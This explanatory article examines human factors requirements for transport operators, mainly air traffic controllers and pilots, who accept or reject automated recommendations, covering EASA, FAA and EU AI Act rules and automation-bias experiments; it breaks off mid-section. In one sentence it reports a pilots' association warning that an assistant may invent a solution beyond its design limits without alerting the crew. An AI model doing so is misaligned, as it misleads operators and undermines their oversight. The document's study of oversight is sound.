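# Human factors requirements for operators who accept or reject automated recommendations in safety-critical transport

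## What does it mean to accept or reject an automated recommendation?

Human factors is the discipline that fits equipment, procedures and jobs to the people who work with them. In transport, it increasingly deals with automated recommendations, where a computer proposes a specific action and the trained person on duty, the operator, decides whether to follow it. For example, an air traffic controller may be watching two airliners at the same altitude on converging tracks. The radar display shows a recommendation to turn one of them 15 degrees to the right, which would keep them safely apart. The controller has perhaps a minute to check the turn against the other traffic, and then either accepts the recommendation by radioing the new heading to the pilot or rejects it and solves the problem another way.

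Other operators face the same kind of task. A flight crew whose destination has closed because of bad weather receives a suggested alternate airport. A rail dispatcher receives a proposal to hold a freight train in a siding so that a late express can pass. The officer of the watch on a ship receives a proposed turn to starboard to pass clear of a crossing vessel.

The heading change, the siding and the turn to starboard are illustrations, but the airport case comes from a real prototype. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes an assistant that takes into account runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections. The crew can go back and forth with it while staying in charge. Rail has working systems similar to the siding example. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems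 in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) cites the Swiss Federal Railways' control system, which offers routing options in real time, and an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway DB.

The time available to decide on a recommendation varies greatly. Planners who balance air traffic up to seven days ahead have ample time to review the software's proposals, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues note, but a controller with two converging aircraft does not.

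Accepting a recommendation means letting the proposed action go ahead unchanged. Any other response, including amending the action, is a rejection. This convention is slightly strict, since a controller who changes a recommended 15-degree turn to 20 degrees has made some use of the advice, but it keeps the counting simple.

### How much the system does on its own

Such systems are usually sorted by the ten levels of automation that go back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard for human factors, lists them. A level 1 system offers no help. At level 2 the system offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it executes an action once the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before executing it. From level 7 upward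 the system acts first. At level 7 it informs the operator afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if it determines that this is necessary. At level 10 it acts with no human involvement.

Operators accept or reject recommendations mainly at levels 4, 5 and 6, and the important difference is what happens if they do nothing. Suppose two aircraft are converging and a radio call takes up the whole minute the controller has to respond to a recommended turn. At level 4 or 5 the system does not send the turn, so the controller has in effect rejected it and the aircraft keep converging. At level 6 the system sends the turn, so the controller has in effect accepted it, perhaps without reading it. Neither default is safe in itself. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA says automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4.

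A single scale of automation levels doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A conflict detector, for instance, might acquire and analyse nearly all of the information but leave the deciding and acting to the controller.

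These scales are good for describing a design but much weaker for predicting what people will do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A designer can use a level to specify who does what, but not to predict how often the operator will catch a bad recommendation.

### The European levels, 1A to 3B

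The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) built its own scale on those four functions. The version below comes from Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance. The last column applies the scale to the heading change.

| EASA level | What the system does | Operator's authority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports acquiring and analysing information | Full | Highlights the two converging aircraft |
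| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Proposes the turn, which the controller then radios |
| 2A, cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | Transmits the turn once the controller approves it |
| 2B, collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | Resolves some conflicts itself while the controller handles others |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | Separates all the traffic; the controller steps in after an alert |
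| 3B, non-supervised automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable | Separates all the traffic with no controller involved |

Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At 2A ("directed"), the operator can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B ("supervised"), the operator can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions relatively independently. At 3A ("safeguarded"), the operator can override only selected decisions, when safety or security requires it.

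Level 1B covers Sheridan's levels 2 to 4, which range from a long list of options to a single proposal. His level 6, which gives the controller limited time to veto a decision, could fall under 2A or 2B, depending on whether the controller can realistically cross-check each decision in the time allowed.

Level 5, where the operator approves an action and the system executes it, is hard to place in EASA's classification. EASA classifies a system as 2A if it carries out actions automatically, even when the operator made the decision. But it also notes that a Level 1 system may include some automatic action, which does not affect its classification. Because EASA says applicants in doubt should assume the higher level, a turn that the controller approves with a click and the system then transmits is best treated as 2A.

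Accepting or rejecting a recommendation works differently depending on whether the system advises the operator or acts under the operator's supervision. An adviser's output changes nothing until the operator does something. A supervised system can go ahead unless the operator steps in, so the operator's job shifts from choosing to watching. The EUROCONTROL paper describes an adviser, its diversion assistant, and a supervised system, a digital assistant for a remote tower, where the controller manages an airport from a distance. The tower assistant takes over repetitive tasks and can carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller watches for abnormal events, such as an aircraft that breaks off its landing or fails to leave the runway. A crew can reject a diversion by ignoring it, but the tower controller has to notice a bad action in time to veto it.

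A system's level on the EASA scale is fixed and reflects the most it can do, while levels of automation in Sheridan's sense can change during operations. A tower assistant that sometimes only advises and sometimes acts by itself therefore keeps the higher EASA level throughout. Issue 2 classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so a conflict solver with hand-written rules has no EASA level, even though the controller using it faces the same decision.

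EASA is still expanding the scheme. Its paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the operator or a link to decisions (EASA, 2026). At this level, the operator has nothing to accept or reject. A draft Issue 3, open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to Level 3 (EASA, 2026).

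### Four outcomes

An operator accepts or rejects a recommendation that is either sound or unsound. A recommendation is sound if a competent operator, with the information available at the time and enough time to study it, would judge the action safe and suitable. The outcome does not determine whether the recommendation was sound, because an aircraft may follow an unsound recommendation to turn and still be safe if a third aircraft happens to slow down.

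Accepting sound advice and rejecting unsound advice are both correct. Accepting unsound advice is over-reliance, and rejecting sound advice is under-reliance.

A hypothetical system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are sound and 50 are unsound. Operator A accepts all 1,000. Operator B rejects 40 of the unsound ones, but also 95 of the sound ones.

| Outcome | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
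| Sound, accepted (correct) | 950 | 855 |
| Sound, rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 95 |
| Unsound, accepted (over-reliance) | 50 | 10 |
| Unsound, rejected (correct) | 0 | 40 |
| Total correct | 950 | 895 |
| Total wrong | 50 | 105 |

Operator A accepts every recommendation and is right 95% of the time, while Operator B is right only 89.5% of the time. Judging them by the number of correct decisions would rank A higher, which is absurd, since A adds nothing to what the automation would do alone. B stops four out of five unsound recommendations but also rejects many sound ones. Only 40 of B's 135 rejections, or about 30%, are justified.

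Which operator is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with A, B avoids 40 wrong acceptances and adds 95 wrong rejections. B is therefore preferable if a wrong acceptance does more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as much harm as a wrong rejection. This condition is easily met when two aircraft are still minutes apart, because a bad turn could end in a collision, while a needless rejection usually means a little extra work. But if the recommendation is the last chance to avoid a collision, rejecting a sound one can be just as deadly as accepting an unsound one.

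The table counts only recommendations that the system issued. It omits any pair of converging aircraft that the software missed, so an operator with a perfect score could still overlook such a pair.

An automated system does not have to ask the operator to accept or reject a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in a power-grid control room that gives evidence for and against a range of options. They credit this design with reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. The operator can still choose badly, but no longer has a single proposal to approve without scrutiny.

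### Trust, reliance and the operator's state of mind

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which the operator expects the system's advice to be sound, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on that advice. EASA's glossary combines the two, defining reliance as the state of a user "choosing to depend on or to trust in" the system. It is better to separate them because one can occur without the other. A controller who distrusts the software may still accept everything it proposes during a rush because there is no time to work out an alternative.

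Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a system and how reliable the system is in the case at hand. In the example above, an operator who expects 95% of the advice to be sound is right on average. But if most of the 50 unsound recommendations come during thunderstorms, the same operator is badly wrong during them.

Situation awareness, in the standard definition that EASA also uses, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For the controller, this means seeing both aircraft, realising that their tracks converge and foreseeing where they will be in two minutes. Workload is the demand that all current tasks place on the operator's attention and mental effort. The FAA warns against workload that is too high or too low, and points out that badly designed automation can cause both, by adding work during a busy landing and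 removing it during a quiet cruise.

Automation bias is the use of automated advice as a rule of thumb instead of actively seeking and processing information. The FAA distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, the operator accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contradictory information. In an error of omission, the operator fails to notice a problem when the automation fails, as with the converging pair that the software missed.

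Automation bias is a way of deciding, while over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, though people often use the terms loosely. An operator who accepts 1,000 recommendations without looking at the traffic shows automation bias every time, even if 950 of them are correct. A controller who checks a proposal carefully but misjudges a climb rate and accepts a bad turn has over-relied on the system without automation bias.

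### Writing a requirement that someone can test

A human factors requirement states, in a form that someone can test, what a system, procedure or organisation must provide so that people can do their part safely. Plenty of published guidance does not meet that standard. The FAA sensibly wants automation failures to be "unambiguously obvious to the user", but two evaluators could disagree about whether the same display complies. The same chapter also recommends that nobody should have to do pure monitoring for longer than 20 minutes at a time, which an evaluator can check with a stopwatch.

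According to EASA, a correct requirement is unambiguous, verifiable, unique, consistent with the other requirements and necessary. The EUROCONTROL paper, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, adds that requirements must fit the actual workplace and that evidence of system performance must be able to verify them. In practice this comes down to four parts:

- a condition: who is working, in what traffic, with the system in what state;
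- a measure: what the evaluators count or time;
- a threshold: how much is enough;
- a method of proof: the test, analysis or inspection that settles the matter.

"The operator shall trust the system appropriately" has none of these. Nobody can observe trust directly, and "appropriately" leaves every reader to pick a different threshold. It also puts the burden on the wrong party, since no amount of effort by the operator will help if the display hides the information needed to spot a bad turn. A testable version might read:

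> In peak traffic within the system's operational design domain, the display, procedures and training shall enable qualified controllers to reject at least 90% of unsound heading recommendations, and accept at least 90% of sound ones, before the last safe moment to turn. The service provider shall demonstrate this in a human-in-the-loop simulation with 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them deliberately unsound.

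The operational design domain is the range of conditions for which the developers designed and tested the system. A human-in-the-loop simulation is a realistic exercise in which qualified operators use the system. The 90% figures are illustrative, and a real project would have to derive its thresholds from its own safety assessment.

Operator A's performance fails this requirement because A accepts all of the sound recommendations but rejects none of the unsound ones. Operator B also fails, but more narrowly. B accepts 855 of 950 sound recommendations (exactly 90%) but rejects only 40 of the 50 unsound ones (80%). Both thresholds are necessary, because a controller who rejected everything would meet the threshold for rejecting unsound recommendations, and Operator A meets the one for accepting sound ones.

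The deliberately unsound recommendations test whether controllers can tell when to refuse. A trial in which the software gave only good advice would show only how often controllers accept it. The FAA requires tests in failure modes as well as normal operation, with representative users in a realistic environment.

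## Which rules and standards set human factors requirements?

None of the rules and standards below sets a figure like the 90% in the sample requirement above. Most require equipment to be designed so that people can use it safely, and leave the thresholds to the manufacturer, the company that uses the equipment and the authority that approves it.

These documents also differ in how binding they are. A regulation binds everyone it covers. An acceptable means of compliance is a method the regulator has published as sufficient to satisfy a rule, but a manufacturer may use another method if it can show an equivalent result. Proposals, guidance and research papers are not binding. A proposal may change after consultation. A regulator can write parts of guidance or a research paper into the approval conditions for a single project, and EASA keeps that option open for its concept paper on machine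 learning.

### The flight deck has a design rule that air traffic control lacks

The most general human factors rule for transport equipment is CS 25.1302, which EASA added to its certification specifications for large aeroplanes in 2007. The manufacturer must show that trained crew members can do their tasks safely with the equipment installed on the flight deck for their use. Information must be clear, and the crew must be able to access it as quickly as the task demands. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that a designer can reasonably expect.

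A certification specification binds a manufacturer once EASA includes it in the certification basis, the list of requirements that a particular aircraft type must meet. EASA also publishes an acceptable means of compliance, AMC 25.1302, which explains how a manufacturer can show that a flight deck meets CS 25.1302. The US counterpart to CS 25.1302, 14 CFR 25.1302, has been a federal regulation since 2013.

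For the diversion assistant described earlier, CS 25.1302 would require the manufacturer to show the crew the information they need to judge a suggested airport, such as runway length and fuel, and to let them choose another. It would not require anyone to measure how often crews accept a bad suggestion. If the assistant ran on a pilot's tablet, CS 25.1302 would not apply, because a tablet is not installed equipment. The European rules for air operations would apply instead, and they require the airline to assess the interfaces of some tablet applications against human factors principles.

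Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the European law for air traffic service providers, has no equivalent general requirement for clear information or predictable behaviour. The regulation, which has applied since January 2020, does require a provider to assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", which covers people and procedures as well as equipment. A provider that installs a heading adviser therefore has to consider the controllers who will use it. The regulation's section on human factors for air traffic control providers deals with drugs and alcohol, stress, fatigue and rosters.

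Design requirements for controllers' equipment instead fall under a European certification scheme for ground equipment that dates from 2023. From December 2025 to March 2026, EASA consulted on changes to the specifications for that equipment, separately from its work on AI.

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL names CS 25.1302 as the source of requirements for cockpits, and the human performance guidance of SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, as the source for towers and control centres. Manufacturers must comply with CS 25.1302 to get an aircraft certified, but the SESAR guidance is not binding.

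### EASA's AI rules are still in draft

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, non-binding guidance from March 2024, has a human factors chapter that fills about 35 of its 283 pages. The chapter covers operational explainability (information for the operator about how the system reached its output), human-AI teaming, interface style, and the handling of errors and failures. Its objectives also cover displayed confidence and what the system does after an operator rejects a proposal.

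EASA took the first step from guidance to rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA kept the consultation open for four months, until 10 March 2026, although Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month period.

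The proposal covers human factors alongside AI assurance and ethics. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes explainability and human-centred design as key elements, which should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. EASA has also moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, as Waller shows in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation on the proposal. It fits better there because how often operators accept bad advice depends on displays, time and training, all of which a simulation can test.

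Two of the proposal's safety provisions also matter to operators. EASA told Halldale that a certified system may not keep learning in operation, and that any update to the model must go through a controlled and documented change process. Without this rule, a controller who had learned over months that a heading adviser does badly in thunderstorms could suddenly find that knowledge out of date. Organisations must also define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations once the system is in service.

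Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. The main new element for human factors is Level 3, where EASA says the human end user may be remote or not present during the operation. An absent operator cannot accept or reject recommendations, so Level 3 has little bearing on this topic.

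The proposal and the concept paper do not change the existing aviation regulations. A second proposal is meant to do that, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including Regulation (EU) 2017/373 and the rules for controllers' licences, ground equipment and air operations. The second proposal could therefore give air traffic control the AI design requirements it now lacks. It had not appeared on EASA's consultation list by July 2026, and a paper that EASA prepared for a September conference describes the first proposal and Issue 3 but does not mention a second proposal.

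Advisory systems will probably meet these rules first. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A system to gain approval before 2035. That leaves Level 1, which includes the heading adviser. Simpler Level 1 products may come earlier. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun alerts and traffic detection as the likely first applications. Both draw the crew's attention to a danger without necessarily recommending a response.

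### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations;
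- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The second and fourth items describe the operator's task almost exactly. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no measure or threshold. A provider could warn controllers about automation bias in a manual and argue that they are aware of it, even if they went on accepting every recommendation. Explanations have a similar weakness. The SCSC Newsletter, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, points out that a technical explanation of how a system works may mean nothing to some of its users.

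Article 14 also does not apply directly to most transport equipment. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two groups. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B contains the laws on motor vehicles, marine equipment, rail systems and, for unmanned aircraft only, civil aviation. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act, including Article 14.

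Article 108 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. This duty covers airworthiness and air traffic management in general, not only unmanned aircraft. Neighbouring articles impose the same duty for ships' equipment, railways and road vehicles. So an aircraft manufacturer doesn't have to comply with Article 14 itself, but with whatever aviation rule the Commission eventually bases on it. That rule may differ from Article 14, because the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account.

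The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. The extension is useful for human factors, although the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* treats it as a technical correction. The original list dealt mainly with equipment, while the added articles concern aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. A requirement about training or authority to refuse a recommendation needs a legal basis in the rules for people. The regulation sets no date by which the Commission must write such aviation rules, but it requires new rules for AI in machinery to apply by 2 August 2028.

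Road traffic management is the exception because Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Article 14 applies directly to these components. For example, if software that recommends closing a motorway lane after a crash counts as a safety component, its provider must meet Article 14 and the road authority using it in its control room must meet Article 26. The road traffic entry in Annex III does not mention air traffic control or rail dispatching.

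In 2026, the European Union narrowed the definition that determines whether such software counts as a safety component. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, service efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies. A system still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if its provider describes it as user assistance. The lane-closure tool probably qualifies because a missed closure could send traffic into the wreck, but software that only adjusts green lights to shorten queues probably doesn't.

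The 2026 regulation also delayed the requirements. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, those for Annex III uses, including road traffic, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. That date may matter most for the many traffic control rooms that belong to public authorities.

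### The United States and the argument over "teaming"

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no AI proposal comparable to NPA 2025-07. Its binding human factors rule for the cockpit is 14 CFR 25.1302. The FAA runs air traffic control itself, so it can write human factors standards into its equipment purchase contracts. The 2003 design standard quoted earlier was one of these, and a new edition replaced it in 2016. The FAA has since added human factors guidance for decision support tools (in 2025) and a safety framework for aircraft automation, neither of which has the force of a regulation.

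The FAA disagrees with EASA about how to describe the relationship between operator and machine. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and lists "managing shared operational authority" as one of the challenges in such teams. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance lists "avoid personification" as a guiding principle. The FAA considers AI a tool that people build and use, and believes that treating it like a person obscures which people are responsible for it.

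There is a reasonable case for the word "teaming". Kirwan argues that once a system can take the initiative and negotiate, control becomes partly shared, and older requirements for displays and alarms don't cover shared control. Good teams are also a useful model for designers. Their members tell each other what they are doing, notice when a colleague is overloaded and speak up when a plan looks wrong, and designers can build and test a function for each of these habits.

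One argument against calling software a "team-mate" is that it cannot be held responsible for anything, whereas the controller is responsible for accepting a bad turn and the provider is responsible for the software. The word may also encourage misplaced trust by leading operators to credit the system with judgement it lacks. Kirwan shares part of this worry. He calls current AI systems "idiot savants" and warns that advanced language models can make users feel they are dealing with a person. But he also writes of "digital colleagues" that have intent and form goals, which is the sort of language the FAA wants to avoid.

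The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the substance as well as the vocabulary. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority and warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. That position is hard to reconcile with EASA's Level 2B, where the operator has only partial authority.

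The dispute over whether the system is a colleague changes little for a system that recommends a turn and waits, because everyone agrees that the controller decides. It matters more at Level 2B, where someone has to answer for the decisions the system makes itself. In either case, a requirement can be worded to avoid the dispute. For example, "The display shall show which aircraft the system has taken into account" is testable whether or not the system is considered a colleague, whereas "The system shall be a good team member" assumes that it is one and is not testable.

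EASA has recently moved partly away from the word "teaming". In its 2026 announcement of Issue 3, it calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" and applies that label to Issue 2 as well. In its September conference paper, it uses similar terms in the table of levels but still credits Issue 2 with the concept of human-AI teaming. EASA and the FAA have worked together despite their disagreement. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA helped develop EASA's proposal as part of a group that included Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

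### Rail, ships and road vehicles

Rail law addresses human factors mainly through safety management. Regulation (EU) 2018/762 requires train companies and infrastructure managers to build human and organisational factors into their safety management systems, with the help of specialists and recognised methods. They must address risks from the design and use of equipment, which would include a dispatcher's advisory software. The technical standard EN 50126-1 (current edition 2017) treats human factors as one influence on a railway's reliability and safety. Neither document sets specific requirements for accepting or rejecting automated recommendations.

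One reason may be that a dispatcher's bad decision is usually less dangerous than a controller's. If software proposes sending an express into an occupied siding, the signalling system should block the route. Most unsound recommendations in rail dispatching therefore cause delays, and a developer could argue that the software is not a safety component. That argument weakens during engineering works or signal failures, when staff may have to authorise movements without the usual protection.

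Ships have a binding rule similar to CS 25.1302. Regulation 15 in chapter V of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, has been in force since 2002. It sets aims for decisions about bridge design and equipment, including presenting essential information clearly, showing the status of automated functions, and detecting human error in time for the bridge team to act. All three help an officer who receives a proposed turn to starboard, but the regulation has no separate provisions for advice that may be wrong.

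The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has also been writing a code for autonomous ships. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one taking effect in January 2032. The code covers ships that crews control remotely or that run with little human involvement, so it mostly concerns supervision. However, the negotiations also included a principle that every such ship must have a human master who is responsible for it, even if that person is ashore. This principle is relevant to any automated recommendation.

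UN Regulation No. 171 for road vehicles, in force since September 2024, comes closest to regulating how an operator accepts a recommendation. It covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible, including manoeuvres that the car proposes and the driver confirms, such as a lane change. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn them if not. Later amendments let the car start some manoeuvres itself, so the driver supervises them rather than approving them. Most drivers have no professional training, shift limits or employer checking their performance, so requirements written for them have to rely more on the vehicle's design, and evidence from cars only partly applies to control rooms.

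| Mode | Document | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, flight deck | CS 25.1302 (EU) | Binding through the certification basis | 2007 |
| | AMC 25.1302 (EU) | Acceptable means of compliance | 2007 |
| | 14 CFR 25.1302 (US) | Binding law | 2013 |
| Aviation, air traffic | Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Binding law, without a general design rule for displays | Applies since January 2020 |
| | FAA guidance for decision support tools | Guidance | 2025 |
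| Aviation, AI | Concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | March 2024 |
| | NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, consultation closed | November 2025 |
| | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, consultation closed | June 2026 |
| | Second proposal, for domain rules | Planned for 2026, not on the July list | None yet |
| | EUROCONTROL's 165 requirements | Research guidance | April 2025 |
| Rail | Regulation (EU) 2018/762 | Binding law on safety management | 2018 |
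| | EN 50126-1 | Technical standard | 2017 |
| Maritime | SOLAS chapter V, regulation 15 | Binding treaty rule | 2002 |
| | Code for autonomous ships | Voluntary first, mandatory later | Timetable: May 2026 and January 2032 |
| Road vehicles | UN Regulation No. 171 | Binding for approvals in countries that apply it | September 2024 |
| Road traffic management | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 |

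### Kirwan's 165 requirements

The most detailed set of requirements in the table has no legal force. Kirwan developed it in HAIKU, an EU research project that built prototype assistants for pilots and controllers. He argues that aviation cannot wait to learn from experience what AI systems need. After screens replaced dials in cockpits, there was a spate of accidents linked to automation before designers and airlines adapted, and AI is developing faster than that technology did.

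The 165 requirements fall into eight areas:

1. human-centred design;
2. roles and responsibilities;
3. sense-making, meaning how people and system arrive at an understanding of the situation;
4. communication;
5. teamworking;
6. errors and failure management;
7. competencies and training;
8. organisational readiness.

Fifty-one of them, a little under a third, also appear in EASA's guidance. Much of the rest is there because a regulator writes what it needs to approve a product, whereas HAIKU set out to help designers and the organisations that would use their systems. Kirwan therefore includes organisational practices, staff competence and well-being, noting that these can affect whether people notice the AI's errors. For example, a clear display will not help a controller who has never practised rejecting a recommendation, or whose manager questions every rejection.

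The set is so broad that no single party can meet all eight areas. Manufacturers control displays and software, while airlines control rosters and training. Anyone using the set therefore has to assign each requirement to someone who can fulfil it, and there may be no authority that checks the organisational ones. The selection also depends on one specialist's reading of the field. Kirwan acknowledges that his historical review, one of the foundations of the set, is "inevitably somewhat subjective". Three HAIKU project teams have applied the requirements to prototypes, but these were at early design stages.

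Kirwan's set concentrates on machine learning systems. It leaves out generative AI, including large language models such as ChatGPT, because he mistakenly believes the EU AI Act currently rules these out for safety-critical systems on the grounds that they hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. The Act now prohibits ten practices, and using a language model in a safety-critical system is not among them. An annex the European Union added in 2026 lists generative AI among the types of technology that official assessors of high-risk systems may be qualified to examine, which would make little sense if the Act banned its use in safety-critical systems. Those assessors do not certify aircraft, so the annex does not clear generative AI for use in aviation.

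EASA does not treat language models as banned either. It places them within the scope of its AI roadmap, as a form of hybrid AI, and put them on the agenda of its AI conference in September 2026. But developers have no settled way to get one approved. Issue 2 leaves language models for later, and the announcement of Issue 3 does not name them among the techniques it adds. A developer would also have to address the danger, described by the European Cockpit Association, that an assistant reaches the limits of its operational design domain and invents a solution without alerting the crew.

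## Why do operators accept wrong recommendations and reject sound ones?

Operators accept wrong recommendations mostly because they check less once a machine has given them an answer. They reject sound ones for more varied reasons. They may have had too many needless alerts or seen the system make a mistake early on, or they may prefer to solve the problem another way. Many of the classic experiments on over-reliance, which date from the 1990s and 2000s, tested students instead of pilots and controllers. The most useful studies of under-reliance tested working controllers.

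### Why checking drops off

Checking a reliable system's recommendations rarely reveals an error. The hypothetical heading adviser described earlier gives 50 unsound recommendations in every 1,000. A controller who takes 20 seconds to check each recommendation spends nearly seven minutes checking for every error found. In busy traffic, that leaves less time for other aircraft. Skipping a check usually causes no harm, so the next check seems less necessary.

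A recommendation also changes the question the controller is trying to answer, from how to separate two converging aircraft to whether anything is wrong with the 15-degree right turn on the display. The controller may never think of a left turn that would have been safer. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from the value in front of them and adjust it too little.

When automation frees controllers' attention, they turn it elsewhere and may no longer know the surrounding traffic well enough to spot a bad recommendation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) suggests that self-doubt can then matter more than blind faith. Pilots who have not been following events closely may assume that they missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong.

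Operators who accept a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or they may have seen it and given it less weight than the computer's message. Linda Skitka draws this distinction in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA. Designers can address the first problem by putting the contrary evidence next to the recommendation, but that will do little for operators who have already seen and discounted it.

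### Pilots and a false fire warning

In one set of trials, pilots made simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the crew alerting system. The system then displayed a false engine fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today.

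The pilots had some reason to act on the warning, because a real fire gets worse with every minute of delay, while an airliner can keep flying with one engine shut down. Their memories afterwards are more troubling. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, very probably describes the same trials, and it reports that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Pilots who believe they saw confirming signs have no reason to check more carefully next time, and an investigator who relies on their account may also conclude that they did check.

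The experimenters also tried to make pilots feel more accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. There is therefore little evidence for requiring managers to remind operators of their responsibility.

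### Students and an aid that was sometimes wrong

Skitka's first experiment measured how much an imperfect aid harmed performance. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

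| Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the totals, since students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

On average, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer when it failed, a net gain of five. But like the earlier comparison of Operators A and B, this count treats all errors as equally harmful. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen, and only one student resisted all six.

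The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but these students put the figure at about 82% on average. They generally trusted the aid too little, yet relied on it too much when it was wrong. Telling them its true reliability would have corrected their estimate but given them no reason to check more. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility also tended to follow more wrong instructions, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.66.

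Both experiments provide good evidence that operators need more than access to source data, meaning the gauge readings, radar tracks or other information behind a recommendation. They do need that access, because nobody can catch a false fire warning without some other sign of whether the engine is burning. But the pilots had five other indicators and the students had perfect gauges, and most of them still followed the wrong message.

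Skitka also tested several simple remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. In training, students learned either that they could check the aid, that they must check it, or that people tend to rely too much on such aids and how to avoid doing so. On average, the students followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

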